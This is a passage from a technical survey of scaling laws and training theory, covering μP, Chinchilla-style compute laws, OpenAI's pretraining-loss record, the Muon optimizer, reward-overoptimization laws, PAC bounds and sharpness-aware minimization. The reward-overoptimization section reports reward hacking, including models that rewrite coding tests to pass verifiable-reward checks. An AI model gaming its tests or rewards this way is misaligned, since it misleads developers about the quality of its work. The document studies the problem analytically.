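The remaining effect of μP's learning-rate rule is a gentler start to training, similar to a warmup period, in which developers raise the learning rate gradually. Kosson and colleagues largely reproduced the benefit by removing μP's scaling and adding a stronger, exponential warmup. However, μP with independent weight decay was slightly more stable at high learning rates, and they still consider it a sound choice in practice.

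Kalra and Barkeshli proposed a different explanation. They listed four differences between μP and a standard setup that divides every layer's learning rate by the width, and trained models with all 16 combinations. Nearly all of μP's advantage came from not dividing the embedding layer's learning rate by the width. Removing that division made the standard setup transfer about as well as μP, and lowering the embedding layer's learning rate under μP brought the instabilities back. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and each configuration ran with only one random seed.

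The two studies partly disagree. Kalra and Barkeshli found some setups that transferred reliably with no weight decay and others that no amount of weight decay could stabilize. But their comparison didn't test the rule that Kosson and colleagues questioned, because both μP and the standard setup divide the hidden layers' learning rate by the width. So the embedding rate could explain why μP beats this standard setup even if weight decay has to undo the hidden-layer rule later in training.

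Users can't judge when μP will work by checking its assumptions, as they normally would with a theorem, because the assumptions fail for most of an ordinary run and the rule can work anyway. A developer who followed the derivation would keep the decay setting fixed and get worse results than one who used independent weight decay, which several teams found by trial and error. Developers therefore need experiments to find the method's limits and decide which parts to drop. The theory still helped, because it led Yang and colleagues to give each layer its own scaling, including the embedding learning rate that Kalra and Barkeshli found to matter most.

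### The compute-optimal law

μP gives the settings for a model of a chosen size but no guidance on the size itself. A fixed budget can pay for a large model trained on little text or a smaller one trained on more. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

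In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University fitted power laws to the losses of many small models. They concluded that most of any extra computation should go into making the model larger, with the number of parameters growing as computation to the power 0.73. Ten times the computation would then mean about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the data. GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

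Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this in 2022, after training more than 400 models. They fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of finite data. Two other methods of estimation also led them to increase N and D in nearly equal proportion, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

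DeepMind had used about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. At 20 training tokens per parameter (D = 20N), compute is C = 120 × N², so the same number of operations would train a model with about 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The loss formula gives 1.94 for that allocation and 1.99 for Gopher, which was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also used a somewhat different optimizer, so the allocation does not account for quite all of the gain.

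The evidence that this result influenced practice is unusually strong. A fitted law implied that the field was building its models too large, the researchers who found it tested the prediction at full scale, and developers changed course. Meta's first LLaMA models, released a year later, had at most 65 billion parameters and were trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens. In a related use, described in its GPT-4 report, OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

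A fitted scaling law can easily be wrong. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams studied similar models but gave conflicting advice about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the earlier team's learning-rate schedules. Tomer Porian and colleagues later reproduced both laws and traced the gap mainly to how Kaplan's team counted computation, warmup periods that were too long for small models, and optimizer settings that didn't suit every size. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Hoffmann team's formula and found that the published constants matched the data poorly. For Gopher's compute budget, those constants give an optimal size of about 32 billion parameters, while the corrected ones give about 72 billion, close to the size of Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built.

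### Training beyond the compute-optimal point

The law predicts the model size and amount of data that minimize the loss for a given amount of training compute. It leaves out the compute needed to use the model afterwards, which is about two operations per parameter for every token read or written. A developer that expects heavy use therefore has a reason to train a smaller model for longer.

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. With its published constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.95 for a model of that size and training length, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla. Training the smaller model would take about 22% more computation, but serving each token would take roughly a ninth as much, so it would use less computation overall after serving about a trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the smaller model's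 loss would be 0.05 higher than Chinchilla's instead of 0.01. Neither set of constants comes from Meta's data, and 1,900 tokens per parameter is far outside the range that DeepMind mainly studied.

Developers who depart from 20 tokens per parameter are therefore still using scaling laws. They use the same kind of curve to minimize a different quantity. Meta also fitted a new law for its largest Llama 3 model. The law predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 39 per parameter. Developers have kept the practice of fitting a law before a large run but not the ratio of 20, which was specific to DeepMind's data and training methods.

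### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

For years, outsiders could not check how closely the leading laboratories' models followed such curves. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and an author of the μP paper, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a common measure for developers. The record gives the average loss per token of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of its own code that the company kept out of training.

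*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, by fitting two straight lines to 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A Chinese account of the post, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the level at which models began steadily producing breakthroughs on open mathematical problems.

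If computation grew steadily, a power law would produce the opposite pattern. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, each tenfold increase in well-allocated computation removes about 30% of the remaining loss above E, so the absolute gains shrink. Unless the break is an artifact of measurement, OpenAI must have increased its spending on pretraining much faster than before, found methods that put it on a lower curve, or both, to speed up sevenfold.

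A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), offers an explanation for the recent gains that doesn't involve a runaway process: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity it already had. This fits the record that Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, with little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and large gains from GPT-5.3 onward. If he and the commenter are right, part of the new slope is catching up and should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but the record is too short to tell.

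Measurement problems could also distort the curve. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) it adopted with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some progress after GPT-4. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the new tokenizer alone would not create a break in 2026. The small size of the held-out set is a more serious concern. Still, the later improvement is large, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reasonably takes it as evidence that pretraining had not run out of gains.

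Loss is also only indirectly related to what a model can do. Two broad capability indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Scaling laws forecast the loss but not which abilities will appear at a given loss, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted this for OpenAI's curve.

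Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would agree on levels of loss and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, responded by publishing his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One difficulty is that pretraining loss does not reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. As of early December 2026, the limits were only a proposal, but laboratories routinely used loss to plan training runs.

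### Muon and the spectral norm

A scaling law assumes a fixed training method, and a better optimizer can lower the loss at every scale. Keller Jordan and colleagues released the optimizer Muon, with code, in late 2024. Muon treats a weight matrix as a matrix that multiplies a layer's inputs to produce its outputs, whereas Adam treats it as a long list of separate numbers.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so the spectral norm of an update limits how much the update can change the layer's output. Suppose G is the gradient of the loss for some weight matrix. Steepest descent under the spectral norm means choosing the update ΔW that reduces the loss most, to a first approximation, among all updates with a spectral norm of at most η. Any matrix can be written as

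G = the sum, over i, of s_i × u_i × v_iᵀ

where the singular values s_i are positive numbers and the vectors u_i and v_i give perpendicular directions of length 1. The predicted change in the loss is then the sum of s_i × (u_iᵀ ΔW v_i). No term in parentheses can be lower than −η, because ΔW stretches nothing by more than η. Every term reaches −η at once when

ΔW = −η × the sum, over i, of u_i × v_iᵀ

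The best update therefore keeps the gradient's directions but sets all its singular values to the same number. If a gradient has singular values of 10 and 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while this update moves equally far in both.

The derivation doesn't cover three parts of Muon. Computing the singular values exactly at each step would be slow, so Muon multiplies the matrix by itself in a fixed pattern five times, which brings all the singular values only close to 1. It also applies this procedure to a running average of gradients, and it uses Adam for the embedding and output layers.

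The derivation also doesn't establish that the spectral norm is the right one. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed in 2024 that a simplified Adam is also steepest descent, under a norm that limits the largest change to any single weight. Only experiments can show which optimizer trains faster. The spectral norm does have some theoretical support. Greg Yang, James Simon and Bernstein showed that μP amounts to controlling the spectral norms of the weights and their updates as a network grows, and Muon controls the updates' norms directly. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon may avoid the shifting alignment that undermines μP's assumptions, and they consider such optimizers a promising alternative.

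Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reported in 2025 that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW, the usual version of Adam, with only about 52% of the computation. To make Muon work at scale, the company added weight decay and scaled each matrix's update according to the matrix's shape. It then used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token. In a preliminary run, attention scores had grown uncontrollably, so Moonshot added a step that, whenever a score exceeds 100, shrinks the weights that produce it. Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 the same year, and Karpathy's nanochat uses it for most of its weight matrices.

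Researchers dispute the size of the advantage. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer carefully in 2025 and found that matrix-based methods such as Muon were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, little of the advantage would remain at the scale of Kimi K2. Moonshot found no such decline in its own scaling experiments, but it did not train a second trillion-parameter model with AdamW for comparison, which would cost as much as training the first.

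## Laws of reward overoptimization

Scaling laws for pretraining predict a quantity that developers can measure directly. Post-training on human preferences is harder to predict because it raises a proxy reward, usually a reward model's score, while developers care about the gold reward, the score that represents what people really want. The two tend to rise together at first, but with enough further training, the gold reward may level off or fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

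Researchers have fitted formulas to this rise and fall and proved theorems about when it can happen. Most of the remedies that developers use predate both the formulas and the theorems.

### A gold model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization with a "gold" reward model in place of real people, who would have had to make an enormous number of comparisons. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

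They compared two ways of optimizing. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's parameters, but it does change which responses come out, so it has a KL divergence from the original policy. Suppose a fraction u of the original policy's responses score below a given response. That response wins only if the other n − 1 samples all score below it, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning responses gives

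KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84, for best-of-16 and only 5.9 for best-of-1,000. It is exact when no two responses tie and an upper bound otherwise.

Gao and colleagues stated their laws in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is 1.35 for best-of-16. With the original policy's gold reward set to zero, they fitted

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

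reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines how fast overoptimization reduces them. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty, which is usually also written as β.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, best-of-16 gains 0.90. The gain peaks at 1 when d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 148 samples. Best-of-60,000 gains only 0.66, and at d = 4 the gain is zero. The decline is more gradual in reinforcement learning, where the gain reaches zero at 2.7 times the peak distance instead of twice.

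The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data the team already had. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate near the start of training.

### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimization. The coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, and in reinforcement learning the team could keep α fixed and let only β fall. More comparisons also helped, though less predictably. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold reward substantially, but training for four passes over the same data made no difference.

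Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because its responses were better to begin with. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The team tested only these two sizes.

The finding most relevant to practice was that a KL penalty increased the proxy reward reached at a given divergence but did not measurably increase the gold reward. The penalty just made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which a developer could also achieve by ending the run early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method doesn't indicate what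 budget would suit the other.

The formula also gives an estimate of the value of fresh data. Suppose a developer covers the same distance d in k rounds and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each round. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, the gold reward rises by β × d × log k. At the distance where a single run would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the single run's gain. That estimate is doubtful because dividing the distance into short rounds relies on the part of the curve that is too steep. The team also cautioned that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

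Another limitation is that the gold model and the proxies share an architecture and may share mistakes. The experiments may also understate overoptimization because they leave out the error that arises when people's labels differ from what they want.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO trains on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether overoptimization still occurs with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven strengths of KL regularization. They used GPT-4's preference for the model's summary over the human-written one as the gold reward.

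All three losses produced the familiar pattern in which quality rises and then falls. Runs with loose regularization often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. IPO was the least prone to this decline. The 1-billion-parameter model was the most prone, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters. The likely explanation is that in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model.

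The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about equally well, and this is essentially the best-of-n formula. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't single out one formula. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was closely related to the quality of the summaries, so developers have to evaluate actual outputs to decide when to stop training.

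### How much comparison data can buy

Gao's team had no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, on pairs chosen in advance, and a KL budget of K. Whatever method the developer uses,

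expected gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof starts from a policy that knows nothing about the rewards and so earns the average reward. An inequality from information theory shows that a policy at divergence K from this one can earn at most K/t + tσ²/2 more, for any positive number t. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K).

The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. A developer can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM, and the largest of N independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average.

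A developer can get close to this ceiling by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which uses all M comparisons and ranks every response. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when the data and the budget are large.

For a dataset of a million comparisons, with p close to 1, the ceiling is proportional to √(log 1,000,000), or 3.72. Ten million comparisons raise this by 8%, to 4.01. Starting from 300,000, a tenfold increase adds 8.7%. Doubling the ceiling reached with a million comparisons would take about 10^24 comparisons. These percentages depend on p. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, going from one million to ten million comparisons raises the ceiling by about 14%.

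The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model from Nvidia and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxies, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this n, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two formulas is better. With noise-free labels, the square root fit better for the larger proxies. When labels were drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, a third of them flipped and the fits fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%. The results therefore support strongly diminishing returns more than they support this exact formula.

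The theorem also describes a ceiling, whereas Gao's curves rise and then fall. If the proxy were ideal, giving each response its expected gold reward given the data, a larger KL budget could never lower the expected gold reward. The decline must therefore come from the trained reward model's departures from that ideal, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't cover comparisons collected in rounds, where a developer chooses new pairs based on the previous round's results.

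### When a proxy is safe to optimize

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. A developer hoping to avoid overoptimization with an imperfect but harmless proxy would need an unhackable one, for which no such change exists.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always makes a definite choice to clean each room or not, but hackable if it can choose at random. For example, cleaning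 the attic with probability 0.6 and nothing else earns a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.6. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleaning the kitchen earns a lower proxy reward, 0.5, but a higher true reward, 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. When two linear functions point in different directions, some change in policy always raises one and lowers the other. The same problem occurs even among policies with a high proxy reward.

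Language models are randomized policies, so practically every reward model is hackable in this sense. The theorem doesn't show whether training will find the harmful change or how much harm it would do. It rules out a perfect guarantee, but no developer was relying on one, and its definition doesn't distinguish a slightly flawed reward model from a terrible one.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training on a proxy reward can end up lowering the true reward. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a many-sided solid with flat faces. In a two-dimensional example, the true reward increases to the east and the proxy reward to the northeast. A walker who follows the proxy heads northeast, and both rewards rise until the walker reaches a fence running north-northwest,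 which marks the edge of the possible policies. Following the fence still raises the proxy reward, but it leads slightly west, so the true reward falls.

This picture leads to a rule for when to stop training. If the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's, training should stop once the proxy reward's rate of increase per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the example, θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 71% of the steepest rate. Along the fence, the proxy rises at only 38% of that rate, so the walker stops at the corner.

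In about 30,000 trials on small artificial environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. This is because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ, and most of them would have kept rising. A developer would need to know θ and track how often the policy visits each state, which is impractical for a language model. The rule suits cases where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

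### Whether a KL penalty is enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that how well a KL penalty guards against a flawed reward model depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

Suppose the reward model overrates a response by more than t with probability 1/t². The chance of an error above 1,000 is then one in a million. A policy that raises this chance to 1% adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Raising the chance of an error above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, at a divergence of only 0.00015. The proxy reward can thus grow without limit while the KL penalty approaches zero and the responses are on average no better than before. If the chance of an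 error above t is e^(−t) instead, both changes require a divergence of about 10, and the penalty works as intended.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. The independence assumption is doubtful because reward models tend to make systematic mistakes, such as preferring long answers. The team also tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for token sequences with extreme rewards found none that a policy could exploit while incurring only a small penalty. The catastrophic case is therefore more relevant to future reward models than to these two.

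A stronger penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, while the KL divergence grows with the ratio's logarithm. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies this penalty to DPO with a one-line change, replacing log(ratio) in the loss with ratio + log(ratio). With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as before under a KL penalty, but only up to about 11 times as likely under the new one.

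The resulting policy provably does nearly as well as any policy that the preference data cover well. Plain DPO lacks this guarantee, as does DPO with an added fine-tuning term similar to the one Meta used for Llama 3. But the bound on the lost reward contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. For R = 4, a reward gap at which people prefer the better response 98% of the time, the factor is about 3,000, and the bound is probably vacuous without many millions of comparisons.

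*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) arrives at the same chi-squared penalty by assuming only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated on the starting policy's behavior. It proves a lower bound on how much the true reward improves under this penalty. The stronger the correlation, the weaker the penalty can be. In RLHF and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, the chi-squared penalty was less sensitive to its weight than a KL penalty and often gave a higher true reward.

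### What developers changed

Developers already had most of their defenses against overoptimization when Gao's team published in October 2022. Laidlaw and colleagues trace the use of the KL penalty against reward hacking to a 2020 OpenAI paper on summarization by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had already adjusted the penalty's weight during training to keep the divergence near a target, which is in effect a KL budget. In April 2022, Anthropic described retraining its reward models on fresh comparisons, and Gao and colleagues cite that work as the reason to prefer that approach.

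Later recipes fit the laws well:

- For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches from its latest models, because a reward model loses accuracy on responses unlike those it was trained on. It also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.
- Google's Gemma 2 report describes a reward model about ten times as large as the policy. For Gemma 3, Google averaged the weights of several reward models.
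- DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training its reasoning model R1, after finding that more steps led to reward hacking.

None of these reports derives its settings from a fitted overoptimization curve. Meta and DeepSeek justify theirs from their own experience. Google's first Gemma report cites Skalse's paper beside the words "reward hacking," where it explains that the company checked its models with a strong automatic rater. The paper's theorem doesn't recommend a rater, so the citation is for the concept of reward hacking and isn't evidence that Google used the theorem.

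Verifiable rewards can avoid the catastrophe that heavy-tailed errors can cause. If a program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its error is bounded. The reward is still a proxy, though. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that such programs usually check only the final answer, so training can reward lucky guesses and made-up reasoning. In coding tasks, a model may rewrite the tests.

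Many developers who train on verifiable rewards have, like JetBrains, dropped the KL penalty. ByteDance and Tsinghua University argued in their 2025 paper on DAPO, a training method, that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Mistral said that its Magistral models drifted far from the reference model even with the penalty, and that keeping a copy of the reference model wasn't worth the computation. The Allen Institute reported that removing the penalty did not lead to overoptimization for Olmo 3. It had kept the penalty for Tülu 3 a year earlier and found that weakening it often lowered average scores. DeepSeek kept a penalty for DeepSeek-V3.2 but weakened or omitted it in domains such as mathematics.

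This trend agrees with the 2022 finding that the penalty does no more than early stopping. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because the stated reasons differ and the 2022 finding concerned learned reward models.

Developers' published recipes include KL penalties, large reward models and fresh data, but not the formulas from the fitted laws. The case that practice would have been different without these laws is weak, since the main remedies came first. The effects of overoptimization are well measured, mostly with gold models in place of people. No developer has published a comparison between a training run planned with one of these laws and a run planned without it.

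The laws have most clearly influenced research. Aouad's team and Thomas Coste and colleagues both reused the gold-model design directly. Coste's team found that combining several reward models conservatively nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that the unhackability theorem, the geometric stopping rule, the heavy-tail result or the chi-squared guarantees have changed how AI systems are trained or evaluated. The chi-squared penalty is the most likely of these to be adopted, because a developer who already uses DPO could test it by editing one line of code.

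## Learning-theory guarantees and differential privacy

Learning theory offers guarantees about how well a trained model will perform on data it has not seen, and differential privacy offers guarantees about how much the model could reveal about its training data. Researchers often cite both, but hardly anyone uses a learning-theory bound to train or select a language model. Differential privacy, by contrast, comes with its own training algorithm, which Google has used to pretrain a model with a billion parameters.

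### The PAC bound

A model generalizes if it does about as well on new data as on its training data. The classic guarantee is the PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct." Suppose that training picks one model from a finite class H, using m examples drawn independently from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((log |H| + log(1/δ)) / (2m))

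where |H| is the number of models in the class.

The proof starts with a single model, fixed before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on the m examples by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). Training chooses a model after seeing the data, so it might pick one whose error on the examples is low only by chance. The proof therefore adds up this bound over all |H| models. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root in the bound on true error.

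A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so log |H| is about 11.1 billion. With a billion examples, the square root is 2.35, so the theorem guarantees only that the true error is at most 235 percentage points above the training error, which is vacuous. With ten trillion examples, the gap shrinks to 2.4 points, which would be useful. Developers do train language models on about that many tokens, but the tokens are not independent, because each one depends on those before it. Whole documents are closer to independent. If the ten trillion tokens form ten billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, the gap is 74 points. The bound is vacuous for any model that gets more than about a quarter of its next-token guesses wrong, and even good models do.

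The same formula explains why developers can do without such bounds. When they score a finished model on a held-out test set, they have fixed the model before seeing the answers, so the class has one member and log |H| is zero. With 10,000 test questions, they can be 95% confident that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

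### Networks that fit random labels

Counting every possible setting of the parameters is a crude measure of how flexible a class of models is, and theorists had finer ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether they could explain why large networks generalize. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks on the result without changing any training settings.

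An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters learned the random labels, reaching 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.8% on the test images, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but it scored 86% on the test images without any of the standard precautions against overfitting and up to 89% with them. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95% of the random labels.

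This result rules out a large family of explanations. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, and here it is close to its maximum of 1. Uniform stability measures how much the trained model can change when one training example is replaced, and it does not depend on the labels. A bound based only on such quantities must give the same number for true and random labels. The gap between training and test accuracy is 90 points for random labels, so the bound must allow a gap of at least 90 points for true labels too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the networks cannot in effect be simple models, because simple models would have failed to fit the random labels.

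Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the particular network that training produces, such as on how far its weights moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some of these bounds get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on different numbers of examples, m, from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), so ten times the data cut it by a factor of 2.7. The bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, or nearly fivefold for the same increase in data. The weights moved further with more examples to fit, and this outweighed the division by √m in the bounds. The effect was strongest when the networks trained on one example at a time and weaker with larger batches.

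Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that uniform convergence, the usual method of proof, can fail completely. This method bounds the gap between training and true error for all the models in a class at once, as the PAC bound does. They constructed simple classifiers and networks that almost always get new examples right. But for a typical training set, one can construct a second dataset, equally typical of the source, on which the trained model gets everything wrong. A uniform bound has to cover every pairing of a typical dataset with a model that training might produce, including this pair, so it is nearly vacuous even if the class contains only the accurate models that training actually yields.

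These are constructed examples, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay. Most language model developers use weight decay, so the theorem does not directly cover their models. The theorem still gives good reason to doubt that a slightly better measure of complexity would have solved the problem.

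### Sharpness-aware minimization

The clearest practical product of this theory came from PAC-Bayes bounds. These bounds apply to a distribution Q over models and replace log |H| with the KL divergence of Q from a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing the data. If small random changes to a network's weights barely affect its loss, Q can spread widely around those weights, which lowers the divergence. A network in a flat region of the loss should therefore have a better guarantee than one in a narrow valley.

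Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, derived a bound of this kind. With high probability,

true loss at w ≤ the highest training loss within distance ρ of w + h(‖w‖² / ρ²)

where w is the list of weights and h is an increasing function. They then turned the right-hand side into something to minimize. Because the exact form of h depended heavily on details of the proof, they replaced it with ordinary weight decay, whose strength the developer chooses.

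Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes the gradient at the current weights, takes a temporary step of length ρ uphill, recomputes the gradient there, and uses this second gradient to update the original weights. For example, if the loss at a distance x from the bottom is 100x² at one minimum and 0.1 + x² at another, ordinary training favors the first because its lowest loss is zero. With ρ = 0.05, SAM favors the second because the highest loss within that distance is 0.1025, compared with 0.25 at the first.

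SAM reduced the error of one well-tuned network from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. SAM needs two gradients per step, so Foret and colleagues gave the runs without SAM twice as many passes through the data to make the comparison fair.

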